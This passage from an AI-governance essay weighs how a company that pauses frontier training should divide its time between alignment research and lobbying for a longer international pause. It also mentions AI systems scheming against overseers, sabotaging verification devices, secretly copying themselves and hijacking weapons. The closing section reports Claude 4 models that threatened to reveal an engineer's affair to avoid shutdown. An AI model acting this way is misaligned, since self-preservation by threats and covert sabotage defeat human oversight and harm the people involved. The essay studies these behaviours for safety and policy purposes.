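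Both plans begin with a stop to training more capable models and a count of the world's AI chips, so a pausing company could ask for those before settling the dispute. It does have to ask for an agreement that covers enough countries, since a pause by the United States alone would last only until China caught up. Scher and colleagues think that even a deal between the two countries might last only a couple of years without global enforcement, because someone else would then catch up.

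### Why a pause may be the best time to ask

Any company can say that AI is dangerous, but its warning is more believable if it also makes a sacrifice it wouldn't make unless it meant what it said. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Companies therefore don't slow down lightly, and others might take notice when one does slow down.

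In 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause in frontier development was needed but that it couldn't pause alone, because less careful companies would overtake it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post from June, says this "reads a lot like lip service" and ignores how a pause would affect everyone else. Another post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, imagines Anthropic pausing alone and how the world would respond. It says the effect would be huge, and that it is far from obvious that worse companies would simply carry on.

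Events later that year offer a little evidence that a rival may respond to a signal. After OpenAI slowed some of its work in August, Anthropic revealed that it had temporarily paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, but it was also worried about rogue AI agents and may have stopped for its own reasons. OpenAI's signal also required fairly little sacrifice, since eWeek reported that its product work and most of its research continued.

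A pausing company also has fresh evidence. If it stopped because its model deceived testers, it can show officials the results and let their experts repeat the tests. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is designed for this situation. When one developer discovers sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model, the others pause too.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A company that waits until it has resumed training will find the same appeal harder to make, because listeners will reasonably ask why it resumed.

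Governments can move quickly once they are worried. Kokotajlo pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to using export controls to stop Anthropic deploying a model. No one can say which policies will be possible in two years, and people in Washington are probably no better at predicting this than anyone else. So a company could reasonably ask for something that looks unrealistic at the time.

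The company should ask early, though, because its bargaining position weakens as the pause goes on. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal if it comes to fear losing control of AI, or if it realises that it can't catch up with the United States. A pause makes that fear more likely by drawing attention to the danger. But each month also shrinks the American lead, and a rival that expects to catch up soon has less reason to sign a deal.

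### A partial pause can end in a faster race

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known warning against this strategy in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky would have supported an immediate pause in AI development if everyone had agreed to it, but he feared that people who campaigned for a full pause would get a partial one.

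If a government banned large training runs but let companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, lifting the ban could cause the sudden jump in AI capabilities that critics of the six-month pause feared, and intensify the international race. If no disaster had happened in the meantime, the public might also decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Other partial pauses might drive researchers to countries without a ban, or remove the most careful people from AI development and leave it to the least careful.

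Tom Davidson makes a similar objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centres. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, companies would be racing with about 10,000 times as much computing power as when the deal began.

The plan's provision for destroying new data centres is meant to address this problem. The chips might need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without starting a world war. The idea is ingenious, but both governments would have to accept an arrangement that each would find humiliating, and it would have to work on the day relations break down. Kokotajlo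 expects difficult negotiations over it and is sympathetic to limiting new computing power instead. MIRI's plan does not avoid the problem entirely, because it lets factories keep making chips under supervision.

Karnofsky did not oppose every partial pause. He thought, with very low confidence, that an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even before other countries joined. Such a law would send them a strong signal. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. This is a problem for a pausing company, because an executive order is the kind of help it could most easily get within a few months.

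A less drastic law might help. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to spend 80% of their computing power on serving customers and only 20% on research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He also expects it to slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. If he is right about the copying, a national slowdown would shrink the American lead less than it seems.

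### Whether anyone will believe the company

Critics of Anthropic's 2026 appeal suspected that its real purpose was to sell shares or shape regulation. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* quotes Kylan Gibbs, chief executive of the AI company Inworld. Gibbs argued that a company that convinces governments AI is dangerous may get to help write the rules, and could use them to limit open-source rivals. A freeze also benefits whoever is ahead when it starts.

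The companies' lobbying has made such suspicions easy to believe. According to Axios, Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

An appeal can serve a company's interests and still be correct. But a minister who can't judge the technical evidence will look at the motive, so the company does best to ask for rules that would hurt it. Plan A would require the leading companies to publish their research methods and let competitors catch up, and it predicts that they will strongly oppose it for that reason. A pausing company that offered to do both, and supported outside audits, would be much harder to accuse of protecting its position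 than one that asked only for limits on others.

### What delay would cost

A longer pause also delays any benefits AI would have brought, including new medicines. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Suppose, as the worst case for delay, that advanced AI would save all of the about 60 million people who die each year, out of a little over eight billion. Slightly less than 1% of the people now alive would then die because of a year's delay, so the delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about seven points, and a thirty-year halt by more than 20. Real AI would save far fewer people, at least at first, and this calculation leaves out future generations, who would have the most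 to lose from extinction. Still, on these figures, people who think the risk is around 10% could support a long slowdown and reasonably reject a thirty-year halt.

Both plans also preserve some of AI's benefits. MIRI would let people keep using today's AI. Under Plan A, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving now, its spread over the next 20 years would change the world about as much as the internet did.

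Many critics think superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to slow it down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the strongest and loudest objection. It is a better argument against signing a ten-year treaty in advance than against extending a frontier pause. The company would be asking for more time because it had already built a model that could take over its research and was afraid to let it do so.

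Extending the pause might also do political harm. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a worldwide pause is unlikely, and that the powers needed to enforce one would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology in the world. Belrose's objection is much weaker against an extension of a year or two than against a halt lasting decades. Governments could enforce the short extension by inspecting a limited number of very large data centres.

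## The case for work that serves both ends

Unlike both camps, a third group doubts that the company has to divide much of the pause between alignment research and seeking outside agreement, because some projects make models safer and also make an extension more likely. Research that uncovers a model's faults can also persuade a government. AI systems that help with safety research can also build the tools for checking an agreement. Strong security keeps the company from losing its lead and makes a deal easier to trust.

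### Research as evidence for governments

In November 2026 a technical judgement about AI safety reached a head of government within days. De Zoete and Burnikell, who direct Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

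On 30 November, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Burnham also had a cyberattack in mind. It had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. A call for an agreement also falls well short of an extension. Still, the letter was largely an admission of ignorance, and Burnham acted on it. So a pausing company may have something worth telling a government even if it hasn't caught its model plotting, because careful tests that fail to establish safety are also evidence.

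Foreign-policy specialists also use this kind of material. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* cites a report acknowledging that a model had shown a capacity for covert sabotage.

In their alignment roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen say that a company that catches its own model scheming should tell the public and keep records that outsiders can check, because rival companies and foreign governments may suspect that it staged the incident. The company should then use the evidence to push for something like Plan A, the verified deal between the United States and China. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a government might remain unconvinced or be too incompetent to coordinate a slowdown, in which case the company might keep catching its models misbehaving and still have to use them.

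The needs of research and persuasion can also conflict. A model that researchers have trained to imitate a schemer makes an easy demonstration, but an official can fairly object that the company put the behaviour there. If the company reports that it has fixed a problem, governments have less reason to act. If retraining only makes the model harder to catch, the company also loses its next piece of evidence. Under the roadmap, AI systems would ideally not learn that researchers have caught them, which is hard to ensure if the company tells the public.

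### AI systems that help build an agreement

The roadmap treats buying time as partly a job for AI systems, which the company can use in three ways. It can make governments more willing to accept the burdens of a delay, for example by demonstrating risks and dangerous capabilities. It can reduce those burdens with better verification technology or AI services that help keep a deal stable. It can also gain lead time directly. The projects listed include helping the US government stop dangerous AI from spreading, cyber defence and attack, surveillance, weapons research, faster industrial growth, and earning money to spend on other efforts.

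The verification projects fit best with safety work. AI systems might design devices that enforce limits on chip use, or search for secret data centres. The systems might also inspect a rival's computers and report only whether the rival is complying, so its other secrets stay safe. Much of this work is easy to check, because one team can build a device while another tries to defeat it. That makes it better suited to AI labour than the conceptual side of alignment is.

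Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen rank safety research first among the uses of AI labour while the systems are weaker. Early systems can already run experiments and build tests, but AI may not be very useful for many of the direct ways to buy time, such as military, cyber and surveillance work, until well after it has tripled the productivity of the company's AI researchers. Buying time becomes a high priority once AI labour is very useful for it. This reason for putting safety research first is probably much weaker by the time of the roadmap's pause, when the company's model can automate AI research.

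A scheming model that designs a verification device could leave a flaw in it, and one that drafts arguments for ministers could steer them. The roadmap therefore lists verification, persuasion and weapons research among the areas where the company needs to keep its AI systems under control. Until the company can control these systems, it can't safely give them much of the work of buying time.

The weapons projects fit badly with the rest. Greenblatt and Larsen mention missiles and drones that could destroy data centres and so might extend a country's lead. They admit that this work is dangerous, partly because AI systems might hijack the weapons. Working on such weapons while asking China for a deal would also be strange.

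Openness about research might serve both ends without any new technology. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argued that Plan A's publication rules would speed up safety science and make an agreement easier to enforce.

### Security, for the lead and for the deal

Greenblatt has argued that, if AI is advancing quickly, the most valuable extra precaution is extreme security by the time AI substantially accelerates research. He wants protection against even a top-priority attack by a major state once AI systems make the people improving AI software more than five times as productive. A company could get this protection by cutting the model off from outside networks, which is conceptually simple, but it could then no longer sell access to that model over the internet.

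Security also makes a deal more credible. A government gains little from an agreement to leave a model switched off if a country outside the agreement can steal a copy and use it. The company therefore has a reason to help improve its competitors' security as well as its own, because thieves will target whichever company is least secure.

Security is in tension with openness because inspectors need to see things that security staff want to hide. The company can ease this tension by guarding the model while publishing many of its safety methods. It can lock up the model, which is a huge file of numbers, but not the research ideas that employees carry in their heads. Publishing everything Plan A asks for would be harder, because that includes the architectures and training methods that make up part of the company's lead.

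Theft may not always be disastrous. A country with far more computing power than its rivals could let them see everything for a while, use its extra chips to do research and build defences faster, and then shut them out. But this is very risky, and a single company with a lead of a few months would be unwise to count on it.

### Clymer's order of priorities

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) puts several of these projects in order. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, which is within a few months of the frontier. Magma's only aim is to prevent AI systems, or people using them, from overthrowing democratic governments.

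Clymer sees three likely outcomes for Magma. It may build AI researchers that are good and trustworthy enough to replace its human ones. Frontier developers may agree on a long pause (more than about four months), which is the outcome Clymer prefers. Or Magma may deliberately let its rivals overtake it.

Until AI makes software research about three times as productive, Magma advances its models at nearly full speed and puts most of its safety effort into preparing for later dangers. Its first priority is raising awareness of the risks, partly by publishing investigations of misalignment. The second is preparing to get safety research from AI systems, and the third is preparing extreme security. Clymer chose these priorities by considering how much each project improves safety for the resources it uses, how useful it would be to other developers, and how much it benefits from starting early.

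The second priority matters because eight months of safety research at ten times the usual speed would amount to more than six years of progress, and much of it would be wasted if nobody had worked out beforehand how to judge the quality of the AI systems' research.

The ranking is less useful to a company that has already paused, because it covers the period before AI greatly speeds up research. Clymer finds it much harder to give rules for the later period, but offers one simple rule, that a company should always choose a coordinated pause if one looks achievable. Clymer also assumed in early 2025 that there was little political will to coordinate, so one company slowing down would not persuade others to do the same. That assumption looks weaker after the July 2026 petition and Burnham's appeal.

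Some research also directly lays the groundwork for an agreement. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer and researchers at American and Chinese institutions proposed minimum safeguards for companies that automate AI research. They warned that AI agents could sabotage safety work, or secretly run copies of themselves on the developer's computers for dangerous purposes. A list of safeguards that people from both countries helped write would make it easier for negotiators to start.

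### Letting rivals overtake

Both the roadmap and Clymer's plan discuss a more drastic option than a pause that ends when the company loses its lead. The company would stop competing, accept that its rivals will pass it, and put all its resources into safety research and warning others. Greenblatt calls this self-immolation, after the act of protest, and Clymer calls it self-destruction.

Quitting the race would free all the chips and staff the company had been using to stay ahead. It might also reduce the pressure on whichever company was now in front. The company's warnings would be more believable, because if it were behind and still competing, officials might suspect it of trying to slow the leader so it could catch up. The company could also give its safety methods to whoever eventually made the handoff. A reader of Clymer's plan added that the company should spend its remaining assets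 on safety, including lobbying, rather than simply close.

Clymer would choose this option only if a coordinated pause is unlikely and the company is about to fall decisively behind anyway. A company near the front can keep gaining computing power and doing relevant research, and still sacrifice itself later. A company six months behind may have only a few months of influence left, so it should use them. Clymer holds this view weakly.

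A company whose lead has run out may have the least persuasive sacrifice to offer. Another reader imagined OpenAI, then in the lead, shutting down because its AI had done something extremely dangerous, and asking other companies to limit their training. The reader guessed a 15% chance that the major players would listen, especially if they saw demonstrations, but expected everyone to ignore a company that did the same without being in the lead. These are guesses, but it seems right that a pausing company's sacrifice is more persuasive while it still leads. If it is ever going to take this option, it should probably announce it before it loses that lead.

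Greenblatt and Larsen worry that rivals might fail to apply the safety methods they received, although the pair caution that this argument conveniently favours staying in the race. They also think the option is very unlikely in practice because chief executives will insist on keeping ahead. Yet they find it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously moral choice.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog described a war game in which the players shut down one company and moved half of another's corporate safety team to new work. This reduced the pressure to race and served as a warning, but the extra safety research achieved little because AI systems had already made human researchers largely irrelevant to it. One game proves very little, but it illustrates how a company could pause too late for its research to help, so that the pause would be useful only as a warning.

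### Different jobs for different people

Even when one project can't serve both ends, two groups might each serve one. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, described this division of labour in notes to a 2023 talk. He saw his job as helping AI developers make the best of whatever situation they ended up in, and thought it was someone else's job to make that situation less dangerous.

This is a sensible way to run a large organisation. An engineer who is good at finding hidden goals in a model may be a poor diplomat, and their worrying about a negotiation would not help it much. This also means that people can write a technical plan for a desperate situation without endorsing getting into one.

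But Shlegeris wrote the notes partly to admit that this habit of mind had affected his own judgment. He thought that companies following the alignment plan in his talk within ten years would still run a 10% to 20% risk of AI takeover. He had come to treat that as fairly low, because his estimate used to be much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with more pessimistic people. On reflection, he called the risk totally unacceptable. He said developers in this position should almost always put a lot of effort into finding an alternative, and that coordination might plausibly bring the risk down to about 1%.

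Most staff can specialise in either alignment research or seeking outside agreement, but the person who divides the work can't. That person has to compare the risk that remains after the best technical effort with the chance of getting more time. If everyone in the company specialises, nobody may notice that the remaining risk is intolerable.

### How people in the field would divide resources

A survey from February 2026 gives some idea of where people in the field would put extra effort. The organisers of a summit on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, questioned attendees before the event. The published results cover the 59 leaders and thinkers who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe before 2100 was 25%.

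Respondents could pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

On a separate scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they gave work on misaligned AI takeover an average of −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. People who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this work, and those who expected this later leaned towards fewer. They gave the highest score, +0.78, to work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

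These results are weaker support for buying time than they appear to be, because the questions concerned the whole field's next dollar or researcher, not how a pausing company should use its staff. Someone could think technical research deserves the largest share and still want the next addition to go to advocacy. The wording was also ambiguous. Jan, a commenter on the results, suspected that some respondents had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed total and given one area less so that another could have more. Slowing or pausing AI wasn't a separate category, though one respondent wanted to add it and give it many more resources.

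The organisers had also invited people with similar views. Critics named five groups that they thought the label "AI safety leaders" should cover, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. Jan added that the summit's reading list had emphasised the danger of people using AI to seize power, which then ranked first in the survey. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

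The essays that attendees wrote for the summit may be more relevant to a pausing company. In them, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money, and the company has to choose between alignment research and outside agreement because it is short of such people.

### A week in a paused company's calendar

In a hypothetical example, a company has ten weeks left in its pause. One of its researchers has found that the company's newest model deceives testers, and only one of the company's computer clusters is secure enough to run that model.

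| Days | What is scarce | Use for safety work | Use for an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | The researcher who found the deception | Working out which of two explanations is right, so that the team knows what to retrain | Preparing a demonstration for a foreign government, giving it, and answering its experts' questions |
| Tuesday to Thursday | The secure cluster | A retraining experiment that needs every chip | Letting the government's testers repeat the original finding |
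| Friday | The chief executive | Deciding with the security team whether to cut the model off from outside networks | Meeting a rival chief executive who might join the pause |

Almost everyone else at the company works without interruption. The finding itself serves both ends, as the third group says, but explaining it to a government takes the researcher four of the 50 working days left, or 8%. This is worthwhile if the demonstration has a reasonable chance of gaining several months. If a different government asks for the same explanation every week, the researcher has only one day in five left for research.

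The chief executive's problem is harder to solve by delegating. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, on the Saturday before his appeal, and planned to speak to Sam Altman within days. One call takes little time, but negotiating a joint pause with several rivals and governments could fill a chief executive's calendar for weeks.

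The company can reduce these conflicts by training a second person to give the demonstration, securing another cluster, and agreeing with rivals in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. Each could take longer to arrange than a short pause lasts, so the company needs to start before the pause.

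## When trying for an extension is worth the research it costs

A company that seeks outside agreement during its pause gives up some research for certain, in return for a chance to do much more later. A simple calculation illustrates how high that chance must be to justify the loss, but most of the numbers are invented and the results are not forecasts.

### The break-even chance

Suppose the pause gives the company *T* months, which is its lead minus whatever it reserves for after the handoff. The company can keep all its researchers on safety work throughout, or give up a share *s* of their time to seek an extension of *E* months. Because of leaks, cheating and early collapse, only a fraction *u* of the extension, the usable share, turns into real safety work. Let *V*(*t*) be the chance of a safe outcome after *t* months of safety work.

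If the company sticks to research, its chance of a safe outcome is *V*(*T*). If it tries for an extension and fails, it has done only (1 − *s*)*T* months of work. If it succeeds, it gets another *uE* months on top of that. With a probability *p* of success, trying gives an overall chance of

*p* × *V*((1 − *s*)*T* + *uE*) + (1 − *p*) × *V*((1 − *s*)*T*)

Setting this equal to *V*(*T*) and solving for *p* gives the break-even chance, the lowest probability of winning an extension at which trying for it is worth the research time:

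break-even chance = [*V*(*T*) − *V*((1 − *s*)*T*)] / [*V*((1 − *s*)*T* + *uE*) − *V*((1 − *s*)*T*)]

The top line is what the company loses by taking researchers off their work, and the bottom line is what an extension would add.

A company that pauses for six months might give up a third of its research time to seek a two-year extension, half of which would be usable. It would then get 16 months of research if the attempt succeeded and four if it failed, compared with a certain six months if it didn't try. These figures include only the company's own research, not any extra time for other companies' safety teams.

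### How fast the returns to research fall

If every month of research adds equally to the chance of a safe outcome, the company gives up two months of research for a chance to gain 12. Trying for an extension is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six, or about 17%.

Research progress is rarely so even, because people try their most promising ideas first. The essay *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers lines of inquiry that vary enormously in promise. If each is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, total progress approaches a ceiling. The curve *V* = 1 − exp(−*t*/6) has this shape, with each month adding about 15% less than the last. The chance of a safe outcome is 49% after four months, 63% after six and 93% after 16. The company now gives up 15 percentage points for a chance of gaining 44, so trying for an extension breaks even at a 33%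 chance of success.

The essay also considers the case where people generate many proposals and pick the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best one improves very slowly as more are added. The break-even chance is 32%, almost the same as before, if researchers produce one plan a month and the chance of safety rises in step with the quality of the best plan so far. Later months are worth more if a few plans are vastly better than the rest and researchers can recognise them. According to the essay, collecting more data usually helps more than thinking for longer, which suggests that a company negotiating an extension should insist on being able to keep running experiments.

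*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives rough numbers for the real curve. Its economic model assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the risk falls by the same proportion every month, it is 61% after four months, 55% after six and 32% after 16, which gives a break-even chance of 21%. The paper also uses a starting risk of 25%, which would give the same break-even chance if the pause cut the risk by the same proportion, because the starting level cancels out. The same method gives a break-even chance of 18% for Greenblatt's figures, which are 75% with almost no effort and 7% with ten years of international cooperation, although his plans differ in much more than time.

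### When nobody knows how long alignment takes

People may not know even roughly how much work a problem needs. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay from the Global Priorities Project, suggests treating each doubling of effort as equally likely to solve such a problem. If the answer could plausibly take anywhere from *x* to *y* months, the chance of having it by month *t* is

log(*t*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

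With a range from one month to 1,000, the research has a 20% chance of succeeding within four months, 26% within six and 40% within 16. The break-even chance of getting an extension is 29%, and it is the same for any range that includes four to 16 months.

The break-even chance changes if the range of possible finishing times is narrower. If the work includes trials that take at least five months, four months of research achieve nothing and the chance drops to 16%. If researchers are sure to finish by month ten, it rises to 44%, because much of the extension would be wasted.

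The 29% also depends on the assumption that nobody had worked on alignment before the pause. If earlier research was worth two years of work during the pause, the company would be comparing 28 months with 30 and 40, and the break-even chance would be 19%. The more of that earlier research carries over to the new model, the closer this case comes to steady returns.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the doubling rule to whole fields. If a field contains many problems of widely varying difficulty, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, each doubling of effort should add roughly the same benefit. The rule may suit alignment, which includes many separate problems, but it becomes unreliable near the beginning or end of a field, and alignment could be near its beginning.

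Deep uncertainty also limits how much the company can gain from either choice. The Global Priorities Project essay roughly defines deep uncertainty as assigning a probability of no more than 30% to any tenfold range of difficulty. At 30%, going from four months of work to 16 adds 18 percentage points to the chance of success, and going from four to six adds five. Even with a 40% chance of winning the extension, well above break-even, a company that tried for it would improve its chance of a safe outcome by only about two percentage points.

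### If alignment needs a fixed number of months

Now suppose that alignment takes a definite number of months, and that anything less achieves nothing.

| Months needed | Six months of research | Failed attempt (four months) | Successful attempt (16 months) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | No difference |
| 4 to 6 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Research |
| 6 to 16 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Seek an extension |
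| Above 16 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No difference |

If the company knew that it needed five months, it should try for an extension only if it was certain to get one, but if it knew that it needed seven, it should try however small the chance.

The company won't know how many months of research the problem needs. The break-even chance of getting an extension is the probability that the problem needs between four and six months, given that it needs between four and 16. Someone who puts 10% on four to six months and 30% on six to 16 should want at least a 25% chance of success before trying. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that people who assume they know the difficulty can greatly overestimate what a little extra effort will achieve. A lead researcher who says that the team needs "about five months" may be making this mistake, and the company should ask how likely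 it is that the team will need seven months, or 20.

Early results may not show whether an extension is worth seeking. Wu (2026) points out in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* that failure can mean either that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. If two months of work fail because the problem is hard, an extension becomes more valuable, but if the idea was bad, the next one might work within weeks. A company that waits to find out which it is will have less time left to negotiate.

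### Extensions that would come anyway, and attempts that backfire

The simple formula assumes that no extension will come unless the company seeks one. But a government might impose a slowdown for its own reasons. In an essay on how to value work on uncertain problems, Cotton-Barratt stresses comparing what would happen with and without the extra effort.

Suppose the same extension has a 10% chance of happening without any effort from the company. With steady returns, sticking to research then yields an average of 7.2 months of work, the original six plus a tenth of 12. Trying for the extension yields an average of 4 + 12*p* months, so the break-even chance rises from 17% to about 27%. The company's effort still has to add about 17 percentage points to the initial 10%.

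A failed attempt might also shorten the lead. The company may have to reveal its model's capabilities to convince a foreign government that the model is dangerous, and that government might respond by speeding up its own programme. If failure shortens the lead by one more month, leaving three months of research, the break-even chance with steady returns is 23%, or 32% if there is also a 10% chance of an extension without the attempt.

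| Break-even chance | Steady returns | Unknown difficulty | Fast-falling returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 17% | 29% | 33% |
| 10% chance of an extension anyway | 27% | 37% | 40% |
| Failure costs another month | 23% | 41% | 44% |
| Both | 32% | 48% | 50% |

These figures would be lower if a failed attempt also did some good, for example by leaving a draft agreement that speeds up the next negotiation.

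### When lobbying takes no researchers

Giving up a third of the research time is a lot. If lawyers and policy staff do all the work, *s* is zero and so is the break-even chance. The company should then try for an extension even if success is very unlikely, unless trying could backfire. If a failed attempt would shorten its lead by a month, the break-even chance is about 8% even when no researcher takes part.

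Most real efforts will fall in between. The researcher in the calendar example spent 8% of the remaining working days on a demonstration for a foreign government. If that slowed all the company's safety research by 8%, the break-even chance with steady returns would be only 4%. The demonstration probably slowed it by less, since everyone else kept working.

The company also has to decide when to stop diplomacy. Cotton-Barratt suggests that lobbying for a set of related policies may follow the doubling rule too. Suppose half a month of research time spent on diplomacy gives a 10% chance of an extension, and each doubling adds five points. One month then gives 15%, two months give 20% and four give 25%. Two months pass the 17% test, but the second month adds only five points, and with steady returns each month has to add more than eight to be worthwhile. The average amount of safety work is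 six months with no diplomacy, 6.8 with one month of it, 6.4 with two and 5 with four. The company should therefore stop after about a month, even though two months would still be better than none.

### Why pessimists should accept longer odds

People who think alignment will be slow should generally accept a lower chance of diplomatic success, because they expect the two months of research they give up to achieve little. In the fast-falling curve, exp(−*t*/6), replacing the 6 with 24 represents much slower research and lowers the break-even chance to 20%. Replacing it with 2 represents research that achieves most of what it can within a few months. Giving up two months then loses a lot, and the break-even chance rises to 63%.

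Kokotajlo doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time, according to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Cox. The essay *How hard a problem is alignment* also says they will "very likely not" finish in time. Someone with views like these might put a 2% chance on alignment taking four to six months of research and an 18% chance on it taking six to 16 months. They should then try for an extension even if the chance of getting one is only 10%.

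Other kinds of pessimism have different effects. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is impossible should halve both lines of the formula, which doesn't change the break-even chance. But this also halves the benefit of trying, so the other downsides of a slowdown matter more in comparison.

Someone who thinks no available extension would be long enough for alignment research to succeed has no reason to seek one for that purpose, but a much longer deal might allow a different solution. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* includes a very tentative estimate that whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) might take three to five years with powerful AI and a massive effort. People could then work at AI speed without having to trust an AI's judgement. A two-year extension would be too short for this, so such a pessimist might prefer a small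 chance of a ten-year deal to a good chance of a two-year one.

It is also possible that researchers will notice most of a model's faults within weeks and never notice the rest. *V*(*t*) would then be almost flat after the first month or two, and neither more research nor an extension would help much.

### What remains in dispute

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how fast the returns to research fall, how likely an agreement is before the lead runs out, and how much of an extension is usable.

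The agreement has to take effect before the company's time runs out, so a treaty that takes a year to negotiate would come too late for a six-month pause. The company may have longer than its lead suggests, though. In the mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival six months behind takes about 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. This figure mostly reflects the model's assumptions about how fast the rival can catch up by itself, but if it is right, negotiators have twice as long. With steady returns, the break-even chance stays at 17% if diplomacy still takes two months of research time, but doubles to 33% if it takes a third of the longer pause.

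The usable share matters just as much as the length of the deal, because the formula multiplies them.

| Extension | Usable months | Steady returns | Unknown difficulty | Fast-falling returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, half usable | 3 | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 years, a quarter usable | 6 | 33% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 years, half usable | 12 | 17% | 29% | 33% |
| 10 years, half usable | 60 | 3% | 15% | 28% |

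A short or leaky extension is a poor bet on any of these curves. A ten-year deal is worth pursuing even if the chance of getting it is very small, provided returns are steady, but it is hardly better than a two-year deal if returns fall fast.

The usable share also depends on what the company does with its chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another mathematical model, a company that moves its research computing into safety work learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, while one that uses all its computing to run existing models for users learns at half the usual speed. If a company moved its research computing into safety work during its own pause but used all its computing to serve users during the extension, it would learn less than a quarter as much in each month of the extension as in each month of the pause. Twelve usable months would shrink to under three, and the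 break-even chance with steady returns would rise from 17% to 72%.

Waiting can also be dangerous because the company still has its existing models. In the same paper, a month of pause is worth less the later it starts, and after about 16 months of rapid AI progress it does more harm than good. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little future risk remains for new knowledge to prevent. This conflicts with the common view that late months are the most valuable. According to the paper, however, stronger models could reverse the result by making safety research more productive. If the danger comes mainly from running the current model, a company seeking a long extension should plan to restrict that model or switch it off.

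## What months of alignment and security work have produced

How much a company loses by taking researchers off their work for two months depends on what they would have achieved in that time. In 2026 researchers could do a lot to fix faults that someone had already found and could measure. They had much more trouble finding out whether a model that passed its tests would also behave well outside them, which a company needs to know before a handoff.

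### Repairing a known fault

The best-documented repair addressed blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In 2025 Anthropic put the models in a fictional company that planned to shut them down, and they sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried several fixes.

They concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap. Almost all of it consisted of conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model worked alone with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting it apparently relied on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, which included a lot of science fiction. One clue came from a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, where the model behaved much worse if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

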